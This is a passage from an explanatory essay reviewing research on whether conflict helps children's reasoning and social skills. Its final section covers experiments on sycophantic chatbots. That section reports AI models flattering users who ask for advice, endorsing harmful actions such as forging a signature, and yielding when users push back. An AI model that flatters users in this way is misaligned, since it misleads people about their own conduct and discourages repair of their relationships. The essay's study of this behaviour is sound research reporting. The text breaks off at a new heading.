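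There is less evidence from children, but it suggests something similar. In a 1982 study of children's moral reasoning, Damon and Killen found that children who had more conflict in their discussions made less progress. Darnon and colleagues note that the "conflicts" in that study were acts of rejection, so the children were probably rebuffing each other more than examining each other's views.

The number of disagreements may also matter. Buchs and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which the only children who progressed more than a control group were those who had five to eight disagreements with their partner, along with explanations. The exact range surely depends on the task, and children who disagreed a lot may have been struggling for other reasons. Buchs and colleagues also list what a child needs before an objection can help, including some grasp of the problem and the ability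 to communicate well.

### Talk that works on the other person's reasons

This suggests looking at what people do with each other's reasons as well as whether they disagree. In transactive discussion, each speaker questions, extends or criticises the other's reasoning. The psychologist Marvin Berkowitz developed the idea with John Gibbs while they were studying why some conversations about moral dilemmas change how people reason.

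In the research described in *The Role of Transactive Discussion in Moral Development* (Berkowitz, 1980), pairs of American undergraduates discussed a moral dilemma for 45 minutes on five occasions, with no researcher in the room. In one dilemma, a man, Heinz, has to decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife's life. Before and after the series, the researchers interviewed each student and scored their reasoning according to Lawrence Kohlberg's theory, in which moral reasoning advances through a fixed sequence of stages.

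Students whose partner was about a third of a stage ahead of them gained about 30 points, on a scale where one stage equals 100 points. Students gained 11 points if their partner was at the same stage and 13 if their partner was further ahead. Neither gain was reliably larger than the 7 points gained by students who had no discussions. Berkowitz thinks a partner who is slightly ahead is easier to follow because they mix familiar reasoning with new reasoning.

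The researchers then compared the transcripts of pairs that had progressed with those of pairs that had not. In one exchange they counted as transactive, a student argues that Heinz does nothing morally wrong if he believes he is doing the right thing. The partner asks whether that would also excuse someone who thought it best to shoot everyone wearing a hat. When the first student dodges the question, the partner asks a harder version of it.

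In one non-transactive exchange, two students discuss whether a plantation owner should help a runaway slave. One says no because the owner has a family to protect, and the other says yes because slavery is rotten. They disagree about a serious matter and both give a reason, but neither responds to the other's reason. In another, friendlier non-transactive exchange, one student says that laws are supposed to help people, and the other agrees and compliments the wording. Saying "I understand what you mean" does not count as transactive either, because the speaker has to show what they understood.

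Transactive talk does not require disagreement. In one of Berkowitz's examples, a student says that people do not normally have the right to help someone die, but that a doctor may if the patient asks. The partner asks what "normally" means, and the student explains that they were thinking of patients in a coma, who can't speak for themselves. The partner has not disagreed, but the student has had to make their view more precise. If this kind of talk produces the benefit, disagreement may help mainly by giving people a reason to talk this way.

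The first test of the idea compared two pairs. Transactive remarks made up 32% of the talk in the pair that had progressed and 6% in the pair that had not. Berkowitz and Gibbs then scored ten more discussions, and later another six, without knowing which pairs had progressed. They again found more transactive talk in the pairs that had. However, they had built their measure by looking for whatever set the successful pairs apart in the same project, so it was likely to find this difference. Students may also have talked this way because they were ready to change. *The effect of peer and adult-child transactive discussions on moral reasoning* (Kruger, 1992) found a similar association in conversations that included children, but it was also only a correlation.

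### Teaching adolescents to argue

Young people do not automatically respond to each other's reasons. Iordanou describes studies in which young adolescents argued about social issues with a series of peers who took the other side. At first they concentrated on explaining their own position and neglected what their opponents said, but with sustained practice they gradually paid more attention to it.

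Kuhn and Crowell (2011), in *Dialogic Argumentation as a Vehicle for Developing Young Adolescents' Thinking*, tested a three-year course of such practice at an American middle school. Two classes of 11- and 12-year-olds had two lessons a week and spent about 13 lessons on each topic. The pupils chose a side and worked with others on that side to collect reasons and predict objections. Then each pupil and a partner from the same side argued by online chat with six opposing pairs, one per lesson. The written record let them reread what their opponents had said and consider how they could have answered it better. Each topic ended with a whole-class debate and an essay.

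A third class had teacher-led discussions and wrote about 14 essays a year, while the classes that argued wrote four. Kuhn explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Argue?* that she chose dialogue over writing because children have conversations from very early on and conversation "has a point in real life".

Every year, all three classes wrote an essay on whether experienced teachers should earn more than new ones, a topic they had not studied. By the end of the second year, the pupils who had practised arguing raised more objections to the opposing position than the pupils who had practised writing, and they still did a year later. They also wrote better arguments on another new topic, assisted dying, and showed more awareness that evidence matters. Nobody in any class conceded a point to the other side in the teachers' pay essay until the end of the third year.

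This study provides some of the best evidence that arguing with peers can improve how young people reason, because the benefit lasted and carried over to subjects they had not argued about. But the classes that argued also had adult coaches, factual answers to their questions and more time on each topic, so the disagreement may not explain all of the improvement. The school had only one comparison class, although the researchers also tested pupils at a similar school nearby.

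The course also fits poorly with the theory that trying to win spoils a disagreement. After each debate, an adult reviewed it with the pupils, awarded points for good moves, took points away for bad ones and declared a winner. By contrast, in a method called constructive controversy, described by Buchs and colleagues, students argue for one position, switch to defending the other, and finally write a conclusion that everyone in the group accepts. According to Darnon and colleagues, the benefits of this kind of exchange shrink when learners are told to win.

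The two findings may be compatible. Kuhn and Crowell's pupils scored points mainly by answering what the other side had said, so they could not win by ignoring it. They also competed in teams, so losing may have reflected less on any one child. But no one has compared their course with a version without scoring, so the competition may have helped the pupils learn, made no difference or hindered them.

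## Does conflict with friends and siblings build social skills?

The evidence that disagreement improves children's social skills is weaker than the evidence that it improves their reasoning. Children who handle disagreements well tend to understand other people better, and schools can teach some of the skills involved. But researchers have not shown that having disagreements makes children socially skilled.

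These claims are easy to confuse. Suppose Ella argues with her brother most days and is also good at settling quarrels at school. The arguments at home may have taught her how, or she may be good at it because she is perceptive. If her teacher then gives lessons on settling quarrels and Ella improves, the lessons may have worked, but her improvement doesn't show whether more arguments at home would help her too.

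### What children could learn from siblings and friends

In a review of research on siblings, Kramer (2010) argues that having no conflict, like having too much, could be bad for children, because they would miss experiences that help them develop. Kramer thinks that moderate, constructive conflict gives children practice in managing disagreements, coping with unpleasant feelings and understanding other people. It may also help them form their own identity.

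Quarrels could plausibly teach children about other people, perhaps more than peaceful play does. A four-year-old who knocks over her brother's tower finds out that he cared about it, that he doesn't believe it was an accident, and that calling it a stupid tower makes him angrier.

Siblings and friends probably offer different kinds of practice. Kramer (2014) thinks sibling relationships are a fairly safe place to learn about emotions because they survive quarrels. In *Peer Conflict and Intrafamily Conflict*, Maccoby (1996) writes that children try harder to moderate conflict with close friends than with family members. So a child may learn how her temper affects people by losing it with her sister, and practise controlling it with her friends. Laursen and Hafen suggest that people may gain more from conflict in relationships they have chosen, because applying what they learned to a new friendship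 may be easier than repairing a damaged family bond.

Some of the best-known evidence comes from the British psychologist Judy Dunn and her colleagues. Laursen and Hafen summarise two of their studies from the 1990s, in which conflict with siblings and friends was associated with greater sensitivity to other people's feelings. But the researchers measured both at about the same time, so either could have come first.

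A 1997 study by Herrera and Dunn is more useful because it followed children over time. Children who argued better as toddlers tended to have better social skills in early childhood. The finding is about how well they argued, so it doesn't suggest that toddlers who argue more will turn out better. A toddler who argues well also already has some social skill, so the study may have measured much the same ability at two ages.

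The University of Cambridge describes a five-year project, Toddlers Up, that studied children between two and six. The project concluded that siblings, and even sibling rivalry, can help children form relationships later. Claire Hughes, one of the researchers, said that interactions with siblings may speed up children's social understanding "in many cases". But siblings also play together, comfort each other and plot against their parents, so their quarrels may have contributed little to the benefit.

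Siblings can also teach each other bad habits. Laursen and Hafen cite a 2004 study in which children who had more coercive conflict with siblings also had more trouble with peers. Their antisocial behaviour then increased faster during early and middle adolescence. A boy who gets the games controller every time he threatens his sister is practising behaviour that won't make him many friends.

Some of the research on friends is about reasoning. In a 1993 experiment by Azmitia and Montgomery, preteens solved problems together, and constructive conflict between friends was associated with better problem solving, especially on hard problems. Laursen and Hafen also cite a 1985 study by Nelson and Aboud, in which younger children responded more maturely to disagreements during a task if their partner was a friend. Friends may be more willing to criticize each other's ideas, or may know each other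 well enough to follow the criticism.

But these results are evidence about how friends think together more than about how well they get on. Even in an experiment, researchers can choose who works with whom but can't easily control how a pair argues, so the pairs who disagreed constructively may have been better at the task anyway.

### How children's arguments change with age

Children generally get better at handling conflict as they grow up, as we would expect if they learn from it, although practice is only one possible reason.

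What children argue about also changes with age. Noakes's review of earlier research in *Developmental and Gender Differences in Peer Conflict* (2004) describes toddlers and preschoolers as arguing mostly about toys and space. In middle childhood, broken promises and other offences against friendship become common causes. Adolescents often fall out over trust. These later disputes are harder to settle by taking turns, so an older child needs better skills just to handle conflict as well as before.

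A 2001 meta-analysis by Laursen, Finkelstein and Betts combined studies of how people of different ages resolve conflicts with peers. Noakes reports that negotiation was the most common choice at every age, but children used coercion more than older people did. Adolescents also used coercion and disengagement. Young adults negotiated a great deal and were the least likely to use coercion.

People still disengage from some conflicts as they become more skilled at handling them. Trifan, Meeus and Branje (2024), in *The dimensionality of the Conflict Resolution Styles Inventory across age and relationships*, describe coercion as giving way to both negotiation and disengagement by late adolescence. Walking away can be sensible when a friend is too angry to talk, but it can also leave the problem unresolved.

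The meta-analysis also compared how people said they would handle hypothetical conflicts with how they handled real ones, and the two matched better as people got older. This is a problem for studies that interview young children, because a seven-year-old may know that sharing is the right answer and still grab the ball. According to Noakes, few studies qualified for the analysis because their methods varied so much, and its broad categories may have hidden smaller differences between ages.

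Noakes cites a 1981 study in which even preschoolers used physical force in fewer than 5% of their disputes over possessions. Their most common tactic was to insist, followed by giving reasons. Not every study finds steady improvement with age. In a 1997 study of pupils aged 11, 14 and 17, who were asked about two imaginary conflicts, the 14-year-olds gave aggressive answers most often and the 11-year-olds least often.

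In *The influence of children's emotional comprehension on peer conflict resolution strategies*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked preschool teachers in Zhejiang, China, to rate how 90 children dealt with conflict. Positive strategies included negotiating, proposing rock-paper-scissors and offering to swap toys. On a scale from 5 to 25, the average score for these strategies was 11.7 among three-year-olds, 15.3 among four-year-olds and 18.6 among five-year-olds. Negative strategies, such as grabbing and threatening, were clearly less common only among the five-year-olds. Teachers may expect older children to behave better, which could have affected their ratings.

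The other study, *Age and Gender Differences in Peer Conflict* (2006), interviewed 120 pupils in the fourth and eighth grades, who would usually be about 9 and 13. The older pupils favoured more cooperative strategies but reported more conflict, so better conflict skills don't necessarily lead to fewer conflicts. Pupils who used effective strategies also tended to have better social abilities.

We would expect these age differences if conflict teaches children, but also if children simply mature. To negotiate a swap, a child needs enough language to propose it and some idea of what the other child wants. Trifan and colleagues point out that compromise depends on abilities such as empathy and taking another person's perspective. A child who developed these abilities during peaceful play or conversations with a parent could become better at handling conflict without having had much of it.

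### Can children have too little conflict?

Some evidence suggests that a moderate amount of conflict is associated with better outcomes than none. In *The Correlates of Conflict*, Adams and Laursen (2007) studied disagreements that 469 young people aged 11 to 18 had with their mothers, fathers and best friends, to find out whether the effects of conflict depend on the relationship.

According to Laursen and Hafen's summary of the results, young people in good relationships did better, or at least no worse, as conflict rose from zero to the group average, and steadily worse as it rose beyond that. In poor relationships, every increase in conflict, starting from zero, went with worse outcomes.

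The outcomes were school grades, delinquency and withdrawal, none of which directly measures social skill. When conflict rose from low to moderate, the only reported improvement was in grades, which were higher for adolescents in better relationships. Their delinquency and withdrawal did not get worse, but those of adolescents in poorer relationships did. The study suggests that moderate conflict is often harmless in a good relationship, but it is weak evidence that conflict helps children get on with other people.

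Laursen and Hafen sketched separate curves for how the benefits and harms of conflict might change as it becomes more frequent, because the same conflict can bring both. For example, a teenager who argues for a later bedtime may gain some independence and also lie awake fuming about the argument.

| Type of conflict or relationship | What may happen to benefits as conflict increases | What may happen to harms as conflict increases |
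|---|---|---|
| All conflict | Rise to a peak, then level off or fall | Fall until conflict is about average, then rise sharply |
| Good relationships | Rise at first, then fall if conflict becomes excessive | Fall at first, then rise |
| Poor relationships | Fall from the start until almost none remain | Rise steadily |
| Constructive conflict | Rise quickly, then level off | Fall quickly at first, then more slowly |
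| Coercive conflict | Fall sharply, then more gradually | Rise steadily |

The shapes of the curves are mostly hypotheses. The curves have no numbers on them, so nobody can use them to work out how many quarrels a week are good for a child. Adams and Laursen's data give some support to the rows about good and poor relationships. Other studies support the general contrast between constructive and coercive conflict, but not the exact curves. Laursen and Hafen don't know where the benefits peak, and they know of no evidence on whether too much constructive conflict does harm. They suspect children get most of the benefit from a fairly small number of constructive conflicts.

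They also assume that having no conflict is harmful, reasoning that people who avoid conflict have to suppress what they want, which makes the relationship feel less close. This must be true of some children, such as a girl who always plays the game her friend chooses because she is afraid of losing the friendship. But two easygoing friends who both like football may have little to argue about, and a count of conflicts would be near zero for both pairs.

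Laursen and Hafen also suggest looking at the ratio of constructive to coercive conflicts, or of pleasant to unpleasant interactions, which may matter more than the number of conflicts. Five arguments in a week probably mean something different to friends who spend every afternoon together than to two children who otherwise barely speak. In their sketches, harm starts to increase quickly once coercive conflicts are as common as constructive ones, but they suspect the real tipping point comes well before that.

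Conflict in different relationships may also add up. *Tipping Points in Adolescent Adjustment* studied 189 adolescents and found that conflict with parents was associated with poor social functioning only when the adolescents also had a lot of conflict with their best friends. Counting arguments in only one relationship could therefore make an adolescent's conflict look moderate when the total is high.

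Children probably also differ in how much conflict they can take. Laursen and Hafen think that some people thrive on dissent, while others become anxious at the slightest provocation. Even an accurate curve for the average child would be a poor guide to what is good for a particular one.

### Why these studies can't show that conflict teaches

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Researchers measured the conflict children already had, or how they handled it, and compared that with how well the children were doing. Several things besides learning from conflict could explain the results.

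The simplest explanation is that socially skilled children argue better. Cao and colleagues also tested how well their preschoolers understood emotions, such as whether they knew that a person can feel something without showing it. Children who understood emotions better used more positive strategies, with a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers interpret this to mean that understanding emotions helps children handle conflict, which is the reverse of conflict building that understanding.

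Much of that correlation seems to reflect age, since older children both understood emotions better and negotiated more. Once the researchers accounted for age and sex, emotional understanding explained only another 2% of the variation in positive strategies, but another 35% of the variation in negative ones. It may therefore do more to stop children grabbing than to get them to suggest a swap. The researchers tested each child at only one age, so the direction of cause is uncertain for both kinds of strategy.

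Friends who see each other often have more chances to disagree. In *The Role of Agreeableness, Neuroticism, and Relationship-Specific Features in Self- and Other-Perceptions*, adolescents and their peers both reported more conflict when they had more frequent contact. Conflict with parents was associated with liking each other less, not with contact. Frequent contact could therefore explain part of the apparent benefit of having some conflict with friends. An adolescent who never argues with a friend may rarely see them, and their problems may come from loneliness. The study also linked the frequency of adolescents' conflicts to their personality traits, which could affect their social lives in many other ways.

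Parents can influence both how children argue and how they behave with friends. NPR (2012) reported that the psychologist Joseph Allen found teenagers who argued effectively with their parents were 40% more likely to refuse an offer of drugs or alcohol than teenagers who didn't argue with them. Teenagers who backed down at home because they thought arguing was pointless tended to give in to their friends as well.

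Arguing with parents may have taught the first group to stand up for themselves. But when parents in the study listened to their children, the children listened to them too. A teenager with parents like that may be more confident for many reasons and have less need to impress friends. Allen advised parents to listen, rather than to start more arguments.

Following children over several years can help show whether conflict or poor grades came first. Adams and Laursen measured conflict and school grades at the same time, but Dotterer, Hoffman and colleagues followed 168 families for two years. More conflict between parents and adolescents predicted a relative decline in school achievement, even after the researchers accounted for earlier achievement. In families with less education, lower maths grades also predicted more conflict two years later. Conflict may therefore harm school achievement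 and may also result from poor grades.

The same could be true of social skills. Trifan and colleagues followed 497 Dutch adolescents for 11 years, along with their parents, siblings, best friends and, later, romantic partners. They found that a general pattern of handling conflict badly, defined mainly by withdrawal, went with increases in emotional and behavioural problems and with less helpful behaviour towards others. They think poor conflict management and poor adjustment probably reinforce each other over time. For example, a boy who storms off whenever he loses an argument may lose friends, and then have fewer chances to learn other ways of handling conflict.

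Children also combine strategies, so studies that examine each one separately can miss important differences, such as the one between a girl who threatens when negotiation fails and a girl who gives in. *Conflict resolution strategy profiles and children's psychological and social adjustment* (2025) therefore sorted 956 elementary-school children into groups by their mix of strategies. It examined how children moved between groups over time and how the groups related to their adjustment. This design can show whether children who change how they argue also change in other ways, but it can't rule out that something else, such as a calmer home or new friends, caused both changes.

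### Teaching children to handle conflict

To find out whether more conflict makes children more skilled, researchers would have to make some children quarrel more than others and compare how well they got on a year later. Few parents would agree to this. Researchers have more often tested whether teaching children to handle conflict helps, which is easier to justify.

Schools use conflict resolution education to teach constructive ways of dealing with disagreements, as Jones explains in *Conflict Resolution Education*. One common version is peer mediation, in which trained pupils help other pupils settle their disputes but don't decide who was right. If two boys have fallen out over a rumour, for example, a mediator might ask each boy for his side, make sure that each has understood the other, and help them agree on what to do.

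The EPPI Centre's *Conflict resolution* summarises a systematic review of school programmes that teach negotiation, conflict resolution and peer mediation. Overall, the programmes had some positive effects. Pupils remembered what they had learned, and some improvements in discipline and behaviour lasted after the programme ended. The studies reported few negative findings. Pupils and teachers at a secondary school in Harrow chose the review's topic because they wanted to know how schools could improve relationships, according to the EPPI Centre's *Conflict resolution, peer mediation and young people's relationships*.

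The results are encouraging, but knowing the steps of negotiation is easier than following them when someone has just insulted you. Improvements in discipline are also an indirect measure of social skill, since pupils may get into less trouble because they settle disputes fairly or because they have learned to hide them from teachers.

Research on aggressive children has produced broadly similar findings. OJJDP, the US government's office for juvenile justice, describes an analysis of 249 articles on school programmes for aggressive and disruptive behaviour, which found generally positive effects. Noakes is more cautious, reporting that programmes teaching social skills, problem solving or anger management mostly succeeded in increasing friendly and helpful behaviour. These programmes had limited success in reducing conflict or negative behaviour, particularly among children with severe behavioural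 problems.

A programme that aims to help children disagree well can succeed without reducing the number of disagreements. Pupils might still argue as often but shout less and reach fairer agreements. An evaluation that only counts quarrels would not measure these changes, and a programme that taught children to keep quiet might even score well on it.

These programmes are the best evidence here that children's handling of conflict can be deliberately changed. But they test guided conflict, so they don't show that children benefit from more conflict in general. The pupils get instruction, practice and often a third person who keeps the discussion fair, while an ordinary playground quarrel may have none of these. If the pupils improve, the guidance is the most obvious explanation, though extra attention from adults may also help. Likewise, if an AI succeeded in helping children with their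 quarrels, that would not show that it should start any.

Teaching children to compromise may also not be enough. In *Youth Negative Affect Attenuates Associations Between Compromise and Mother–Adolescent Conflict Outcomes*, Laursen, DeLay and Richmond studied conflicts between 271 adolescents and their mothers, questioning the adolescents at about age 11 or 12 and again a year later. When they considered compromise together with negative emotions such as anger, the negative emotions explained almost all of the harm to the relationship, both at the time and a year later.

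An agreement may do little for a relationship if both people are still angry with each other. Laursen and colleagues conclude that advice to negotiate may disappoint families unless it puts similar emphasis on reducing negative emotion. The study was about mothers, but anger could matter even more between friends, who can stop seeing each other.

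## What do experiments show about people who use agreeable AI?

People who are still angry after a quarrel often tell someone else about it. If they tell a chatbot, it gets only their side of the story and often approves of it. In experiments, people whose chatbot had just approved of their side were surer that they had been right than people whose chatbot had criticised them. They were also less willing to attempt repair, which means taking steps to mend the relationship, such as apologising or hearing the other side. These effects look smaller and less consistent when the comparison is with a chatbot that takes no side.

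Both of the main papers tested only adults, whose social habits are largely formed, so we can't tell from their results how a nine-year-old would respond to agreeable AI.

### How often chatbots flatter people who ask for advice

Across 11 models, Cheng and colleagues found that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On about 3,000 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models' average was "48% higher". These figures seem to be differences in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design, and no rate can be 49% higher than zero. (The models' rate on those posts was the 51% mentioned earlier.) If so, the models endorsed the person's actions in about 87% of the general cases, more than twice as often as the human advisers did.

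The 87% is a share of only the replies that clearly endorsed or rejected what the person had done. Cheng and colleagues left out the rest because they couldn't reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. For the general questions, this left a median of 885 replies per model out of 3,027. With the Reddit posts, they made each model give a bare verdict of at fault or not at fault, which ordinary users rarely ask for. When they counted in other ways, the models still endorsed people's actions much more often than humans did.

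The Decoder reprints GPT-4o's reply to someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human answer explained that a park has no bins because visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, again counting only clear replies. The set included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

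Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives more recent figures, from real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Anthropic took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

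Anthropic's 25% and the 51% from the Reddit posts measure different things. Every approval of a Reddit poster went against the forum's verdict, whereas many of Anthropic's users had presumably done nothing wrong. Also, the grader was a version of Claude, which may miss some flattery that a person would notice.

Users can also draw flattery out of a chatbot by arguing with it. They pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Anthropic thinks Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it more likely to yield, especially when it has only one side of the story. Pushback and flattery may also occur together because long conversations have more room for both.

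Anthropic then used these patterns to write invented relationship problems and trained its next models on them. In a test where models had to continue real conversations that had already turned sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often on relationship questions as Opus 4.6. Other changes to the model may explain part of the drop. Still, the result suggests that developers can reduce flattery substantially, so experiments based on older models may overstate how much flattery people get now.

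### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans to test how flattery affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being a Reddit poster whom the forum had blamed in a dispute about something like housework or relatives. They then read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as one about leaving somebody out, and discussed it live with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

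Afterwards, everyone rated how right they had been on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The table shows the average rating among people who got sycophantic replies minus the average among people who got critical ones.

| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
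|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past dispute, in a live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

All of these differences are statistically reliable. They were smallest in the live chats, which were closest to how people use chatbots. In those chats, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than people who talked to the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to repair the conflict.

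In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote to the other person. In their messages, about 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than agreeing that one should apologise, although apologising to an imaginary relative is easier than apologising to a real one.

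The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain these results. For example, a man who is cross that his sister missed his birthday dinner may not have considered that she had just worked a night shift, and a reply that only sympathises with him won't prompt him to.

Sycophancy had much the same effect on these judgements whether the reply was written in a plain, machine-like style or a warm one. The effect was also similar whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply, even though they trusted the AI less. So telling people that they are talking to a machine, or giving it a cooler tone, probably won't protect them.

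Sycophancy had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, and many people did. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated the sycophantic and critical chatbots as equally objective. The sycophantic replies rarely said outright that users were right, and tended to justify them in neutral, academic-sounding language. In three other experiments, described in Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (2026), people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased but disagreeable ones as highly biased. These results differ on how people see a critical chatbot, but in both cases people thought the sycophantic one was fair.

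Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, and their stated likelihood of returning to the same adviser with similar questions was about 13% higher. A developer who trains a chatbot on users' ratings could therefore make it more sycophantic without meaning to.

However, being less willing to apologise isn't always a mistake. In the live chats, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, whatever the user had done. Someone who left a bully out of a party may not owe the bully an apology, so suggesting one could be bad advice. The live chats are better evidence that a chatbot can influence how people see their own quarrels, but in the imagined disputes the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, so those are better evidence that flattery misleads people.

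Comparing praise with condemnation also leaves it unclear which changed people's minds. If condemnation made people more apologetic and praise did nothing, the results would look the same. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. When they tried replies meant to be neutral, people often took them as approval.

### Three weeks of advice

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. A second step removed any approving language from the neutral AI's replies. Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee worked on this research too, so the two papers don't come from rival research groups.

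In the first experiment, 228 adults each described a personal problem, then rated how important different kinds of support would be from either an AI or someone close to them. Emotional support, such as understanding and care (*d* = 0.77), and esteem support, such as recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.64), mattered much more to people thinking about someone close than to those thinking about an AI. Practical information mattered about equally to both groups.

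In the second experiment, 391 people discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and esteem support (*d* = 0.73), but not reliably higher for information. So flattery provided the kinds of support people mainly look for from friends and family.

Next, 592 people named someone they would normally confide in, discussed their problem with a chatbot, and predicted how a conversation with that person would go. After using the sycophantic AI, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (*d* = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.27). These are small differences in what people expected, and they might still have had the real conversation and found it as easy as ever.

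In the fourth study, which lasted three weeks, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. The challenging AI questioned users' views and offered counterarguments. A hidden message told it to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations on subjects such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where the user might be making a mistake, because uncritical approval could do the most harm there.

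The table compares people who used the sycophantic AI with people who used the neutral one.

| What people reported | Result with the sycophantic AI |
|---|---|
| Preference for advice from close friends and family over AI | Weaker by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale (*d* = 0.33) |
| Satisfaction with their social interactions | Lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (*d* = 0.26) |
| Time spent with other people | No reliable difference (*d* = −0.05) |
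| Feeling understood by other people | No reliable difference (*d* = −0.18) |
| Intellectual humility, or readiness to accept that they might be wrong | No reliable difference (*d* = 0.01) |
| Seeing themselves as better than the average person | No reliable difference (*d* = 0.09) |

By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends or family. Of the four main outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance, only this one changed reliably. The others were feeling understood by people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself.

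The lower social satisfaction is more worrying but less certain. The difference is about a fifth of a point, and both groups were fairly satisfied. The researchers preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the result is less convincing than a difference in a main outcome would be. A study with many measures is likely to find a few differences by chance.

It also isn't clear that flattery made people less satisfied than they would have been without a chatbot. Participants rated their satisfaction in weekly surveys, but those with no AI took only the first and last. The sycophantic AI may have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral one may have raised it, perhaps by helping people see a friend's side. Either would be a reason to prefer the neutral AI, but only the first would mean that flattery was harmful.

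Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people were comparing their friends with the chatbot. Those who used the neutral AI felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 points among those who used the sycophantic AI. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. People may become more annoyed with a friend who needs to hear a story twice if a chatbot always seems to understand straight away.

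This explanation is plausible, but the analysis can't establish it. One of the two measures that make up the gap is how understood people feel by others, and people who feel misunderstood by their friends will tend to be less satisfied with their social lives whichever chatbot they use.

The result for time with others is more reassuring, since one worry about agreeable AI is that it will replace human company. But everyone in the AI groups had the same number of scheduled conversations, so the trial couldn't show what would happen if people who enjoyed the flattery could talk to the AI as often as they liked.

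Longer use could also have different effects. People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI over the three weeks, even though it kept no record of earlier conversations. Many chatbots now keep such records, which could strengthen the feeling. The sycophantic AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots', and people said they were more likely to act on it. Someone who follows such advice for a year may lose friends, which a three-week study wouldn't show.

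The researchers looked for people who might be especially vulnerable, such as those with weak social networks or a lot of trust in AI advice, but did not find that the effects were concentrated among them. People enjoyed the flattery at the time, but after three weeks the researchers found no difference in emotional well-being between those who used the sycophantic AI and those who used either of the other two.

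### Flattery against neutrality, or against criticism

Ibrahim and colleagues report one result that seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues. They thought people might have become less satisfied because the sycophantic AI had turned them against the friends and relatives they discussed with it. To check, they ran another experiment with 1,099 people on interpersonal conflicts. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral AI did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

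Yet in the earlier experiments, a single exchange made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. The results could differ because the experiments compared flattery with different things. Suppose that people rate how right they were at 5 out of 7 before they talk to anyone, and that criticism lowers the rating to 4, while flattery and neutral replies leave it at 5. Researchers who compare flattery with criticism will find a difference of one point, and those who compare it with neutral replies will find none, even though flattery had the same effect in both experiments.

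This explanation fits a result from the three-week trial, in which people who used the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not reliably more certain than those who used the neutral one. The choice of comparison might also explain why the trial did not find that sycophantic AI inflated people's self-image, whereas Hedrih reports that sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to think they were better than average. Those experiments also used disagreeable chatbots, which may have lowered people's opinions of themselves.

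But the researchers also measured different things. A woman who cancelled a holiday with a friend can be sure she was right without blaming the friend for being upset. She can even understand exactly how the friend feels and still see no reason to apologise. So flattery might make people more satisfied with their own conduct without making them think worse of the other person. That would fit both sets of results, even if the comparison made no difference.

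A third possibility is that the neutral AI also reassured people. Cheng and colleagues found that people often heard approval in neutral replies, and someone who confesses to a chatbot and gets a balanced list of considerations may feel excused even if the list contains no approving words. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to give people sycophantic, neutral and critical replies about the same quarrels, then ask everyone about blame, perspective, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise.

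The argument that AI should disagree with its users would be weaker if people did just as well with a neutral AI as with a challenging one, because developers could then just remove the flattery. The three-week trial included both, but every planned comparison was with the sycophantic AI. These comparisons don't show whether the challenging AI did better than the neutral one on social satisfaction, time with others or feeling understood by people.

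Ibrahim and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers can make this comparison without running another trial. Each group had roughly 340 people, so the comparison could still miss a small benefit. The trial's main results give developers some reason to remove flattery, but not yet to have the AI oppose users instead.

### A supportive chatbot or a stranger

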